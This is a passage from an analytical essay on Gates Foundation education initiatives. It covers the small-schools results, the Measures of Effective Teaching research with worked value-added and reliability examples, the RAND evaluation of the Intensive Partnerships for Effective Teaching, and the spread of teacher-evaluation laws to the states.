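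In the 2016 commentary *Small Schools*, Jack Schneider calls this pattern "policy churn", in which backers expect a transformation, declare a modest success a failure and start again with something else. The criticism is fair about the timing, but the foundation deserves credit for funding the research that later contradicted it.

Gates's verdict was partly right. He judged the schools by college readiness, and only a quarter of students at New York's small schools met that standard in mathematics, the same as elsewhere in the city. Most students also fell short in English, but the small schools raised the share who met the standard by nearly 7 percentage points. Gates was asking whether the schools had reached a target, but a funder deciding whether to continue also needs to know whether students did better than they would have otherwise, and at what cost.

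New York's gains were hard to see in the national results because they were combined with results from everywhere else. Suppose a funder backs equal numbers of schools in ten cities. Graduation rises by 9.5 points in one city and doesn't change in the other nine. The average gain is less than 1 point, too small for most evaluations to detect, so the funder drops the whole programme, including the version that worked.

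Picking out the best site afterwards can also mislead, because one of ten cities with no real effect will still come out on top by luck, just as luck puts many small schools at the top of rankings. Luck doesn't explain New York's result, which is based on thousands of students and recurred in each entering class. Chance alone would produce a result this large less than one time in a thousand.

Even without the lottery results, the foundation could see that its programme had more than one version, since it had already decided in 2005 to move away from conversions. It could have done so while still opening new schools in cities that ran a serious competition for them. In the lottery comparisons, the small schools that New York opened from 2006 to 2008 did at least as well as the earlier ones, though only 13 of those 33 programmes had enough applicants to be included.

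## The Measures of Effective Teaching research project

Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist, did much to shape the strategy that replaced small schools. In October 2007 he met Bill Gates in a New York hotel and argued that schools kept raising the formal qualifications for teaching, though these were poor predictors of who would teach well. Gates had a heavily marked copy of a 2006 paper in which Kane and two colleagues analysed 9,400 classrooms in Los Angeles. Students whose teachers ranked in the top quarter gained five percentile points relative to similar students, while those with teachers in the bottom quarter lost five. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Tom Kane on Effective School Reforms* (2025), the foundation agreed in 2008 to fund more research and committed $60 million.

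The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project was the closest thing to a designed research agenda that the two donors paid for. The foundation chose one question, brought in researchers from about twenty universities and other organisations, and wanted results in time to influence state policy. Kane led the work as a deputy director of the foundation, but he had also proposed it, so the donor did not simply impose the agenda on the researchers.

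The project studied whether a school system can measure good teaching reliably. Principals do not assign students to teachers at random, so a teacher who looks effective may just have students who are easier to teach.

### Three instruments

About 3,000 teachers in seven districts volunteered. The researchers measured their teaching in three ways.

The first measure was value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raised students' scores on the state test. The second was classroom observation. Teachers recorded their lessons, and trained observers scored the videos using a rubric that describes each level of performance on a list of teaching skills. The main rubric, Charlotte Danielson's Framework for Teaching, covers skills such as managing behaviour and leading discussions, on a scale from one to four. The third was a survey called Tripod, in which students rate how supportive, challenging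 and orderly their class is.

The researchers also tried a written test of how well teachers understood the ways students learn a subject. Teachers who scored high on it were not noticeably better at raising achievement, so the researchers left it out.

### How a value-added estimate works

The calculation starts by predicting each student's score from the previous year's. In its simplest form:

predicted score = a + b × last year's score

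The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from all students in the same grade and district. A teacher's value-added is the average difference between the students' actual and predicted scores. In this example of an invented class of three students, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.7. Scores are in standard deviations from the district average.

| Student | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
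| A | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

The teacher's value-added is (0.10 + 0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 3 = +0.10 SD, even though the class finished slightly below the district average. The MET researchers also adjusted for students' backgrounds and their classmates' earlier scores.

One year's estimate contains a lot of luck, such as a few disruptive students or a bad test day. If *T* is the variance of teachers' true effects and *E* is the variance of the luck, averaging over *n* years divides the luck by *n*:

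reliability = T ÷ (T + E/n)

A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores contain no luck. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reported that mathematics estimates for the teachers in its experiment had a standard deviation of 0.244. It used the similarity of teachers' scores in two successive years to estimate the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.161. Squaring these figures gives a total variance, *T* + *E*, of 0.0595 and a variance of true effects, *T*, of 0.0259, so the variance due to luck, *E*, is 0.0336.

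| Years averaged | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0259 ÷ 0.0595 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.0259 ÷ 0.0427 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.0259 ÷ 0.0371 | 0.70 |

With only one year of data, the best forecast is the teacher's score multiplied by its reliability. A mathematics teacher who scores +0.20 SD this year will probably produce about +0.09 next year. For middle-school English, the reliability was only 0.12. Kane and his colleagues warned that many states and districts did not make this adjustment, and their own test showed that unadjusted scores made the differences between teachers look more than twice as large as they were.

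Averaging a teacher's results over several years removes luck only if that luck varies from year to year. If a principal gives the same teacher the hardest students every year, three years of data will make a wrong estimate of the teacher's effectiveness look more certain.

### Shuffling the classes

To find out whether this happened, the researchers combined each teacher's three measures from 2009–10 into a composite score, which they used as a prediction. Principals then identified groups of two or more teachers who taught the same subject and grade and could take each other's classes. The principals drew up the class lists for 2010–11, and analysts at RAND randomly assigned the lists to teachers. In six districts, 1,591 teachers received a randomly assigned class. The main analysis covered the 1,181 who taught grades 4 to 8.

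Many students did not stay with their assigned teacher, because students changed schools, teachers changed grades, or some principals ignored the assignments. The share who stayed ranged from 66 percent in Dallas to 27 percent in Memphis. The researchers corrected for this with the same kind of division used for New York's school lotteries. The correction was large, because when a student's assigned teacher was rated one unit higher, the student's actual teacher was rated only 0.29 units higher on average. In the results, a value of 1 means that students gained exactly as much as the earlier ratings predicted.

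| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| State tests, both subjects | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.20 |
| State mathematics test | 1.04 | 0.77 to 1.31 |
| State English test | 0.70 | 0.28 to 1.11 |
| Tests with more demanding questions | 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.96 |

The mathematics result is impressive because the ratings predicted the differences between teachers in the same school roughly correctly, even when teachers were assigned to classes at random. Students also enjoyed the higher-rated teachers' classes more, though they did not report working harder.

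The English result is weaker than it looks because the researchers dropped the teachers with the top 1 percent of value-added scores. With those teachers included, the estimate falls to 0.38 and is no longer statistically significant. Much of the difference came from one fifth-grade teacher whose students averaged 1.46 standard deviations above the district in 2010 and 0.48 below it a year later. Kane and his colleagues had good reason to think the data were wrong, but a district that used the same scores to award bonuses would have ranked this teacher near the top.

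The predictions were also right only on average. Some teachers rated in the bottom tenth produced larger gains than teachers rated well above them.

### More observers, not just more lessons

*The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) tested how many observers a fair rating needs. In Hillsborough County, Florida, 53 school administrators and 76 experienced teachers gave more than 3,000 scores to videos of 67 teachers. Scores varied more between observers than between lessons. A harsh observer will probably be harsh again, so having the same person watch a second lesson does little to correct the rating.

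To see how much this matters, consider a hypothetical case in which true differences between teachers have a variance of 4, differences between observers have a variance of 3, and differences between lessons have a variance of 1.

| Observations | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One observer, one lesson | 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 1) | 0.50 |
| One observer, two lessons | 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 0.5) | 0.53 |
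| Two observers, one lesson each | 4 ÷ (4 + 1.5 + 0.5) | 0.67 |

Ho and Kane found several actual combinations that reached at least 0.65. One cheap option was having extra observers watch only part of a lesson. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reported that principals scored their own teachers somewhat higher than outsiders did but ranked them in much the same order.

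Adding observers cannot correct a bias they all share. IES, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education, reported that English teachers with more minority students tended to get lower scores on two of three rubrics, including Danielson's. English teachers with lower-achieving students also got lower scores on Danielson's rubric.

### The critique by Rothstein and Mathis

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, and William Mathis of the University of Colorado reviewed the final papers within weeks. Both the review and the project had backers with a stake in teacher evaluation. *Researchers Critique Final 'Measures of Effective Teaching' Findings* (Sawchuk, 2013) noted that the centre that published the review had received money from the National Education Association, a teachers' union opposed to test-based evaluation. The Gates Foundation supported groups that campaigned for new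 evaluation systems.

Rothstein and Mathis (2013), in *Review of Two Culminating Reports from the MET Project*, accepted that value-added scores seemed unbiased for typical mathematics teachers with typical students. They mainly objected that the experiment had missed the teachers whose scores were most likely to be biased. Students in the experiment had started about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of others in the same schools, and fewer had special needs. Principals are also most likely to undo a random assignment when the teacher specialises in difficult students.

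In Denver, for example, some groups mixed teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking students with teachers who were not, so following the random assignment could have left those students without a qualified teacher. Many schools did not follow it, and Denver contributed almost nothing to the result.

Kane and his colleagues had anticipated part of the critique. They had found no significant evidence that higher-rated teachers drew different kinds of students or were more likely to lose students from the data. They also stated that their estimates applied only to classes that complied and to comparisons within a school. These checks support the result for the teachers in the experiment, but Rothstein and Mathis were right that it cannot be extended to those who were left out.

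They also questioned whether there was a single quality to measure. The foundation had assumed from the start that other measures of teaching should predict gains in test scores. This made those gains a proxy measure, an easily measured stand-in for the result a funder cares about. But a composite designed to predict value-added and one designed to predict observation scores ranked teachers quite differently, with a correlation of only about 0.4.

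Combining the measures into one score required choosing a weight for each. In middle-school English, a composite that gave test gains 81 percent of the weight correlated at 0.69 with a teacher's effect on the state test, but its reliability was only 0.51. Equal weights lowered the correlation to 0.53 and raised the reliability to 0.76. The project recommended giving test gains between a third and a half of the weight. Rothstein and Mathis replied that no statistical method can determine which parts of teaching matter most.

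The Gates Foundation opened the project's data to outside researchers. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the project's random assignment of teachers to classes to study how teachers affect students' performance on open-ended tasks, persistence and effort. Teachers had large effects on these outcomes, but the usual measures for evaluating teachers were only weakly related to those effects.

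### The grants came before the answer

The foundation did not wait for the project's results before acting on the idea behind it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The foundation agrees to fund the research |
| 2009 | The foundation offers districts grants to rate teachers and act on the ratings; Congress funds Race to the Top |
| 2009–10 | Researchers collect the first year of data |
| 2010–11 | Researchers assign classes at random |
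| January 2012 | First results on classroom observation |
| January 2013 | Results of the random assignment |

The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching thus began about three years before anyone knew whether the ratings would hold up under random assignment. Memphis, Hillsborough and Pittsburgh took part in both the Partnerships and the MET project. States were also rewriting their evaluation laws, and the MET project released interim results in 2012 because that work was "already under way".

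Kane had a reasonable case for moving quickly. States were going to redesign their systems anyway, and evidence that arrived in 2015 would have been useless to them. He and his colleagues could also draw on earlier research in Los Angeles. But districts that had already negotiated their plans could not easily change them. Kane recalled in Education Next's *Develop and Validate — Then Scale* that every partnership site had pledged to use the project's findings, yet only Hillsborough brought in observers from outside a teacher's own school. He also came to see the low compliance in Memphis as an early warning that districts would struggle to carry out their plans.

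If the experiment had shown that value-added scores mainly reflected which students a teacher got, the foundation would have had to abandon or rebuild a programme already running in seven places. The result was favourable, at least in mathematics, so the foundation's assumption that it could measure effective teaching mostly held. The foundation had also assumed that measuring teachers would improve teaching, which the MET project did not test.

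### From measuring to improving

A district can use a rating to advise teachers, reward them or dismiss them, but Rothstein and Mathis pointed out in 2013 that little evidence supported any of these uses. A value-added score is a single number, so a teacher cannot learn from it what to change. American experiments with bonuses had not raised value-added scores. MET also tested its measures on teachers who had nothing to gain from a high score. Once pay or a job depends on a score, teachers have reasons to drill students for the test or avoid difficult classes, and the score becomes less accurate. Kane and his colleagues gave a similar warning and recommended testing the measures again under those conditions.

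Even accurate ratings have a limited effect when a district uses them only to dismiss teachers. Suppose a district replaces the 5 percent of mathematics teachers with the lowest scores after one year. If scores follow a bell curve with the project's figures, these teachers' scores would average about 0.50 SD below the mean. Multiplying by the reliability of 0.44 gives a true shortfall of about 0.22 SD. If every replacement is an average teacher, their students gain a lot, but they are only one student in twenty, so the district's average rises by about 0.01 SD that year. Repeating this every year could add more, but most replacements would be beginners, who tend to struggle in their first year.

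Using the ratings to advise teachers looks more promising. Kane cites studies in Cincinnati and Chicago in which teachers who received feedback based on Danielson's rubric later raised their students' scores. In a federal study of eight districts, feedback improved students' performance in mathematics but not reading. In Tennessee, students of low-rated teachers did better after their teachers paired up with stronger colleagues. In each case, researchers tested a specific use of the ratings against a comparison group.

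The foundation could have paid for many such trials before it funded whole districts. Kane estimates that a trial that assigns individual students within the same classrooms needs only about 1,000 students to detect a gain of 0.10 SD in mathematics. A trial of feedback would need more students because it has to assign teachers, but still far fewer than there are in a district the size of Memphis. Kane now thinks the foundation should have started with small pilots, and that the research should have continued after 2013 to study the problems districts were having, such as principals who would not give their own teachers low ratings.

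## The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching and the RAND evaluation

The foundation paid seven school systems to overhaul how they managed all their teachers, without running pilots first. Three were districts: Pittsburgh; Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa; and Memphis, whose schools merged with those of surrounding Shelby County during the initiative. The other four were charter networks with most of their schools in California: Alliance College-Ready Public Schools, Aspire, Green Dot, and Partnerships to Uplift Communities (PUC).

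Each site had to give each teacher a score that combined classroom observation with student test growth. The theory of change was that administrators would make better decisions once they had the scores.

| Decision | What the foundation expected |
|---|---|
| Hiring and placement | Sites recruit more promising teachers and place the best ones in schools with the most low-income minority students |
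| Tenure and dismissal | Weak teachers leave and strong ones stay |
| Training | Coaches work on the weaknesses that a teacher's ratings reveal |
| Pay and promotion | Bonuses and senior posts keep strong teachers in the job and have them help their colleagues |

These decisions would improve teaching across each site. Low-income minority students would then score higher, and more of them would graduate and go to college.

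### The cost

The final evaluation, published in June 2018, put direct spending at $575 million, of which the Gates Foundation had paid $212 million, according to Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*. The following year Stecher and colleagues revised the figures to $597 million and $237 million, which raised the foundation's share from 37 to 40 percent. Most of the rest came from the sites' general funds, federal grants and other local sources.

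This was a lot of money per school by the standards of education philanthropy. Chalkbeat's *The Gates Foundation bet big on teacher evaluation* reports that direct spending was a few hundred dollars per student per year, or 1.5 to 6.5 percent of a site's budget. Annenberg's grants in Chicago had peaked at $67 per pupil, so a shortage of money is a less likely explanation for the results here.

Direct spending also leaves out the time that principals and teachers spent on evaluations, which the evaluators valued at about $73 million for the 2014–15 school year. Including that time nearly doubled the cost per student in some districts.

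### What the evaluators could compare

The foundation hired RAND and AIR to evaluate the initiative, and they began in July 2010, about a year after the first grants. Every year they surveyed teachers and school leaders, and interviewed central office staff and teachers from a sample of schools. Until 2016 they reported mainly to the foundation and the sites, which used the findings to make corrections along the way.

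The researchers estimated the effect on students with difference-in-differences, using similar schools elsewhere in the same state as the comparison group. The design's main weakness is that three of the four states imposed their own teacher-evaluation rules on the comparison schools during the same years, so the results in those states cannot show whether rating teachers is better than not rating them.

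California was the exception, so the charter networks offered a cleaner comparison than the districts.

All four states also changed their tests during the initiative. High school students no longer all took the same mathematics tests, so the evaluators could not estimate the initiative's effect on high school mathematics at any site.

### Almost every teacher was effective

Each site took about two years to design its composite score. Staff had to agree on what good teaching looks like, choose a rubric, and train and certify observers. Regular observation was new to some veteran teachers in Pittsburgh, who told the researchers that no principal had ever observed them before.

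By the end of the initiative, however, most sites rated only 1 to 2 percent of their teachers ineffective, and the share of teachers in the top categories had grown.

A low share of teachers rated ineffective does not prove that the ratings were wrong. The share depends on where a district sets the cutoff, and no natural line divides effective from ineffective teaching. Pittsburgh gave a substantial number of teachers low ratings in the first two years, when the ratings had few consequences. The union objected, and central office staff told the evaluators that during negotiations the district had lowered the score ranges at least once so that fewer teachers would risk a low rating.

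The rise in ratings over time is better evidence of inflation. At some sites, newly hired teachers got higher composite scores each year, but the evaluators' own value-added estimates for these teachers showed no improvement. Experienced teachers' composite scores rose by a similar amount. The most likely explanation is that observers had become more generous, not that the sites were hiring better teachers.

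Two practical problems made the scores less informative. Many teachers taught subjects or grades without a standardised test, and for the test-based part of their score some sites used the average growth of their whole school, which could not distinguish an excellent art teacher from a poor one at the same school. Observations also took so much of principals' time that some sites made them shorter or less frequent, although the foundation's own research had found that fair ratings needed more observers. Other sites let additional administrators do some of them.

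Most teachers told the evaluators that the measures, especially classroom observation, were a valid guide to how well they taught, and most thought evaluation had helped them improve. But teachers in the three districts were highly sceptical that the system was fair or that it should carry serious consequences. A majority of them had at first expected students to benefit in the long run. After several years far fewer did, though most principals still expected this.

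### Dismissing very few teachers

Across the sites with data, about 1 percent of teachers lost their jobs for poor performance in 2015–16. The three districts had rules for using low scores to deny tenure, begin an improvement plan or consider dismissal, but few teachers scored low enough for the rules to apply. The charter networks offered no tenure and set no fixed criteria, though they considered ratings when renewing contracts.

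More low-rated teachers left than before, some by choice, which was one of the few ways the initiative worked as planned. But the evaluators found that too few left to noticeably raise the average quality of teaching.

A hypothetical calculation, separate from the evaluators' estimates, shows why. Suppose that teacher quality follows a bell curve and that a teacher one standard deviation (SD) better than average raises students' scores by 0.15 SD. Suppose also that a district identifies its worst teachers without error and replaces them all with average ones.

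| | Worst 2 percent | Worst 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| How far below average they are, in SDs of teacher quality | 2.42 | 1.86 |
| Loss to each of their students (× 0.15) | 0.36 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Gain in the district's average score (× share replaced) | 0.007 SD | 0.022 SD |

The district-wide gains in mathematics are equivalent to about two and a half days of a 180-day school year in elementary school and about eight days in middle school.

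Even these figures overstate the gains, because real ratings contain errors and many replacements are beginners. But the gains could add up to 0.07 SD with 2 percent of teachers replaced, or 0.22 SD with 8 percent, if a student spent ten years in the improved district and none of the benefit faded. The larger figure is similar to the effect of small classes in Tennessee's Project STAR.

Reformers had expected to replace a larger share of teachers. The Fordham Institute's *Undue Process* recalls the confidence of 2009 and 2010, when the economist Eric Hanushek and others argued that replacing the bottom 5 or 10 percent of teachers would raise achievement and economic growth. A rating system that identifies only 1 or 2 percent cannot produce gains of that size, even if a district replaces every teacher it identifies.

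The evaluation could not have detected a gain as small as 0.007 SD. Its flat results therefore provide little evidence on whether replacing weak teachers helps students, since the sites replaced so few.

### Hiring and placing better teachers

All the sites changed how they recruited teachers. Some made it easier for struggling schools to hire or formed partnerships with local colleges. The evaluators found little evidence that the teachers hired were more effective as a result. The best teachers were also no more likely to stay than before the initiative.

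The evaluators found that before the reforms began, low-income minority students in all three districts had teachers about as effective as other students' teachers, or slightly more effective. The plan to move strong teachers to these students rested partly on reformers' mistaken belief that such students usually had weaker teachers. There was no gap to close, though the districts could still have tried to give these students better teachers than everyone else.

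Their access to good teachers did not improve at any site, and in Hillsborough it got worse. The district had offered cash and extra support to teachers who would move to high-need schools. Central office staff said teachers were reluctant to move because they expected it to be harder to get a good value-added score there. Value-added scores are supposed to adjust for students' earlier scores, but few teachers would risk their rating on an adjustment they did not trust. So the evaluation system made it harder to place teachers where the foundation wanted them.

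### Training that did not follow the scores

The foundation had better reason to expect results from training, since trials elsewhere had found that feedback from observations could improve teaching. The sites offered plenty of training, including workshops, online videos, meetings with colleagues and, increasingly, coaching, but they struggled to match it to the needs of individual teachers.

Stecher and colleagues found that the sites changed little about their training in the first couple of years because the new measures were not yet ready. The scores, once available, may not have been detailed enough to identify what a teacher should work on. The sites found few existing programmes to copy and lacked the capacity to develop their own. They also had difficulty keeping records of individualised training.

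Most school leaders said they suggested training based on a teacher's ratings. But the sites generally did not require teachers to attend, track who did, or check whether those who attended taught better afterwards. The sites therefore could not tell which training was worth paying for.

Low-rated teachers were more likely than others to report receiving individual coaching, so the ratings had some influence on who got help. However, they were generally no more likely than higher-rated teachers to say the help was useful. Teachers at every site thought their training was good for their students, but the evaluators' measures of teaching showed little evidence of overall improvement.

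The results varied a little by place and subject. Value-added rose slightly among mathematics teachers in Hillsborough and Memphis, and rose more among reading teachers in Memphis. It fell significantly among reading teachers in Hillsborough and Pittsburgh.

### Pay and promotion

The sites generally changed pay and promotion after the other reforms. All seven eventually offered extra pay for effective teaching, but they differed in how much they paid and how many teachers received it. Teachers liked the idea of such pay much more than the schemes their sites adopted.

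| Site | Agreed that outstanding teachers should earn more | Said their site's pay system motivated them to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough | 90% | 32% |
| Pittsburgh | 73% | 51% |
| Memphis/Shelby County | 91% | 30% |
| Alliance | 92% | 72% |
| Aspire | 96% | 65% |
| Green Dot | 78% | 24% |
| PUC | 80% | 32% |

Alliance and Aspire were the only sites where a clear majority of teachers said the pay system motivated them. Teachers' answers do not directly test whether bonuses change how people teach, and someone who already works hard may honestly say that money makes no difference. The foundation also hoped that bonuses would keep good teachers from leaving, but the evaluators' data on what teachers did showed that retention of effective teachers did not rise.

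The foundation had also wanted career ladders, in which teachers move up through positions with growing responsibility and pay, but no site built one. The districts created a few positions for coaches and for mentors to new teachers in struggling schools. The charter networks created more positions, with a wider range of duties, and changed them as their needs changed.

### What happened to students

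The main results are for 2014–15, six years after the first grants. "None" in the table means that the evaluators found no statistically significant effect.

| Site | Mathematics, grades 3–8 | Reading, grades 3–8 | High school English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough | None | None | None |
| Pittsburgh | None | None | Gain |
| Memphis/Shelby County | None | None | No estimate |
| Charter networks | Loss | None | Gain |

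Of eleven estimates, two show a statistically significant gain, one shows a significant loss, and eight are indistinguishable from zero. About one test in twenty gives a significant result by chance when there is no effect, so one such result among eleven would not be surprising. Three are harder to attribute to chance, and there may have been real effects in both directions.

Chalkbeat's coverage of the 2018 report also described harm to elementary and middle school math achievement in Memphis, but the evaluators' revised 2019 summary shows no significant effect there.

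The charter networks improved in high school English but got worse in mathematics in the lower grades. Most of their comparison schools had no new state mandate, and the charters had no tenure rules and most had no union. If state mandates and union contracts had been the only things hiding the plan's benefits, the benefits should have been clearest in these networks.

### The hopeful report of 2016

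Two years before the final report, the same researchers sounded more optimistic. In June 2016, RAND's *Interim Findings on Teacher Reform Effort Show Small Positive Impact* reported that the effects on students had begun to trend upward in 2013–14. The text was more cautious than the headline and said that, with a few exceptions, the reforms had no significant effect in the early years. Brian Stecher, the lead author, said the sites were "hopeful that the upward trend will continue".

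RAND published revised achievement results that September. In them, Gutierrez and colleagues concluded that most effects through 2013–14 were insignificant or negative, and that only mathematics in Pittsburgh's lower grades had clearly improved. They still thought the reforms "might be on the way to having a positive effect".

The next year's data did not support the forecast. The table compares Gutierrez and colleagues' estimates of each district's effect in 2013–14 with the results a year later.

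| District and subject | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, mathematics, grades 3–8 | +0.10 SD | No significant effect |
| Pittsburgh, reading, grades 3–8 | +0.02 SD | No significant effect |
| Pittsburgh, high school reading | −0.08 SD | Significant gain |
| Hillsborough, reading, grades 3–8 | +0.03 SD | No significant effect |
| Hillsborough, high school reading | −0.08 SD | No significant effect |
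| Memphis, mathematics, grades 3–8 | −0.18 SD | No significant effect |
| Memphis, reading, grades 3–8 | −0.02 SD | No significant effect |

Pittsburgh's most promising result was no longer significant, and its high school reading estimate went from a loss to a gain. The interim high school figures had shown gains of 0.15 SD for black students in Pittsburgh and 0.10 SD for poor students, which is hard to reconcile with an overall loss of 0.08 SD unless the remaining students did far worse. Estimates that change this much from year to year are a poor basis for predicting later ones.

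The case for an upward trend rested on five of the six estimates for grades 3 to 8 having risen in the latest year. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would rise about 11 percent of the time. Reading and mathematics scores in the same district also tend to move together, which makes that result more likely. The June announcement did not mention high school reading.

RAND also said in the announcement that every site was keeping its best teachers at higher rates than its worst, but this may have been true before the initiative too. The final report compared retention before and after the initiative and found that effective teachers were no more likely to stay than before.

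The researchers had reason to expect a delay. The sites had spent two years designing their measures, and Michael Garet of AIR pointed out that such an overhaul "does not happen overnight". But supporters of a programme can always point to the next year's data, and the evaluators had not said in advance how much improvement would count as success, or by what date.

### Did the initiative do harm?

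Jay Greene, who headed the education reform department at the University of Arkansas, thought the final report was much too gentle. He argued in Education Next that its results were "null to negative" rather than merely short of the foundation's goals. He accused the evaluators of drawing their conclusion from the final year and from each site separately. They had not combined all the sites and years, and he thought that doing so would probably show a significant loss in test scores.

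Greene also found the results on graduation and dropout in a separate 196-page volume of appendices. Pittsburgh's dropout rate fell by 1.3 to 3.5 percent, depending on the year. In Memphis and Shelby County, the initiative appeared to lower graduation in every year but one, by as much as 15.7 percent. The charter networks showed the same pattern, with graduation falling by up to 6.6 percent. Hillsborough's dropout rate rose by about 1.5 percent in one year.

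These figures justify his complaint about the summary, which said only that graduation rates looked no different from those at similar schools. The losses still count against the program even if comparison schools improved because of new state evaluation mandates, since the expensive version of the reform would then have done worse than the cheaper one.

But Greene's case that the initiative caused the harm is weaker, especially in Memphis. Scores there fell sharply in the first three years, when the district was building its rating system and had hardly begun to use it. They began to recover after the district had put more of the plan in place. The district also went through a merger, and the evaluators could not construct a good match for it from other Tennessee districts. Adding up all the years, as Greene suggests, would give a lot of weight to the period when the initiative had changed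 least.

The losses in the charter networks are harder to dismiss. Judging by the whole record, the initiative produced no general benefit and may have hurt some students.

Greene's cost estimate needs a similar adjustment. He multiplied the $73 million of staff time in 2014–15 by seven years and added the direct spending, for a total of about $1.09 billion. If the sites spent little time on the new evaluations during the two years of design, the total falls to about $940 million. Some of that time would have gone into the old evaluations anyway. Even so, the headline figure left out a large cost in staff time.

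### The evaluators' explanations

Stecher and his colleagues drew on years of watching the sites to suggest several possible reasons for the initiative's failure, but they did not claim to know why it failed.

One explanation was incomplete implementation. The sites had not carried out any of the reforms in staffing, training or pay fully or as the foundation had planned, partly because they had no successful models to follow. This explanation fits the evidence on training particularly well, since the sites' failure to link training to ratings came from not knowing how to do it rather than from refusing.

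A second explanation was that the ratings were used both to help teachers improve and to decide their pay and employment, and these uses conflicted. Teachers who want help have reason to let an observer see what goes wrong in a lesson, but they have reason to hide it if their pay or job depends on the observer. Most sites dealt with this by favouring help over dismissal. Even so, Stecher and colleagues found that some teachers worried they would eventually lose their jobs because of the measures. The final report advised reformers not to underestimate the resistance that serious consequences can cause.

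The evaluators also pointed to events outside the sites' control. Besides the changes in tests, two states cut their education budgets, and some districts changed leaders. These events surely made the work harder, but the new tests and budget cuts also affected the comparison schools, so they do not easily explain why the sites did not outperform those schools.

The last possibility was that the plan would not have worked even if the sites had carried it out. Stecher and colleagues suggested that improving teaching might not be enough to transform results for low-income minority students, who may also need better early education, family support and help with social and emotional skills. This may be true, but teaching hardly improved during the initiative, so the evaluation cannot show what better teaching would have done for students.

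Matt Kraft, an education researcher at Brown University, did not think problems with the rollout excused the results. He told Chalkbeat that these districts were "very well poised" to carry out the reforms, and that their results suggested the package itself had limited potential. This is a strong argument against this particular package, because the foundation had picked willing sites and given them money, expert advice and several years. A plan that these sites could not carry out would probably fare worse in an ordinary district.

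RAND's findings are less persuasive about teacher evaluation in general, because studies of evaluation reforms in Chicago, Cincinnati and Washington, D.C., found more positive effects.

The final report also recommended that future reformers measure how fully each policy is carried out, so that they can connect the parts of a reform to its results. The sites had changed hiring, pay, training and dismissal in overlapping stages, which made it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of any one change.

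After the final report, the foundation and the researchers looked for lessons in the schools that had improved most. *Variation in Improvement Among Schools in the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching* (Garet, Robyn and colleagues, 2020) used a survey and a qualitative study to identify factors associated with better results. Such research can suggest ideas to test in a trial, but it cannot establish that they work, because some schools improve faster than others by luck.

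### After the grants

The sites kept parts of the initiative despite its disappointing results. They continued to observe teachers with a rubric and to combine several measures into a rating, and they kept many of their new hiring policies. They kept some of these practices because they found them useful and others because state law now required them.

The districts dropped some of the most prominent parts of the initiative. Pittsburgh ended its merit pay system. Hillsborough stopped using peer evaluators, experienced teachers who observed their colleagues. Teachers' unions have long favoured this kind of evaluation, but district officials said a few rude or hostile evaluators had turned many teachers against it.

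Cost made it harder for districts to keep every part of the programme. The foundation had paid about 40 percent of the direct cost across the seven sites, and a district that wanted to continue had to replace that money from the same budget that paid for classroom teachers. Hillsborough, for example, had to keep paying peer evaluators to observe lessons instead of teaching. The foundation had persuaded districts to start the programme, but each district still had to decide every year whether it was worth more than other uses of the money.

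In October 2017, before the final report appeared, Gates told a meeting of urban school leaders that the foundation would no longer invest directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluations and ratings. When the report came out in June 2018, Allan Golston, who ran the foundation's work in the United States, told Chalkbeat, "We have taken these lessons to heart". By then the foundation was putting more emphasis on better curricula.

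The foundation had also moved away from small high schools before the main results came in, but that decision was hastier. This time the evaluators had been sending it reports for years, and the final results gave it little reason to reconsider.

One of its next programmes, Networks for School Improvement, paid intermediary organisations to help groups of schools study their own results and try changes, much as Annenberg's Bay Area project did. RAND's *Evaluation of Networks for School Improvement* summarises four 2026 reports on the programme. The programme improved some student outcomes and had no effect on others. The researchers also examined which kinds of support from the intermediaries were associated with larger effects on students.

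## Teacher evaluation in the states, Washington and Dallas

While the Gates Foundation's seven sites were trying out their rating systems, states began to require similar ones. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 states and Washington, D.C., overhauled how schools evaluate teachers between 2009 and 2017. On average, the reforms brought students no measurable gains. Washington and Dallas, which went much further than most states, got better results.

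### How the idea became law

States' main incentive to adopt new teacher evaluation systems came from the federal government. In Race to the Top, the Obama administration offered $4.35 billion in competitive grants to states that were short of money after the recession. A state's application scored higher if it promised to rate teachers partly on student results and to use the ratings in staffing decisions. States also wanted to escape the No Child Left Behind rule that every student be proficient by 2014, and the administration required new evaluation systems in exchange for a waiver. Thirteen states started their systems in the 2013–14 school year alone.

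States had good evidence of a problem when they signed up. Besides the research on differences between teachers, a 2009 report by The New Teacher Project, an advocacy and training group, had found that schools rated nearly all teachers satisfactory. They had much less evidence that tougher ratings would help. The Gates Foundation's random-assignment test of the measures appeared in January 2013, and the first careful study of Washington's system, which the administration had promoted as a model, followed in October. By then many states had designed their systems in a hurry to meet federal deadlines.

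Foundations helped to spread the idea, though it is hard to say how much difference they made. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff 2019) names both the Measures of Effective Teaching project and the Intensive Partnerships among the initiatives that encouraged these reforms. The Gates Foundation had also funded advocacy groups and released interim findings while states were rewriting their laws. But the administration was pushing the same policy at the same time, and states had strong reasons to compete for federal money anyway, which weakens some critics' inference that the foundation's money produced the laws. The foundation probably made the policy easier to adopt, but the federal incentives might have been enough without it.

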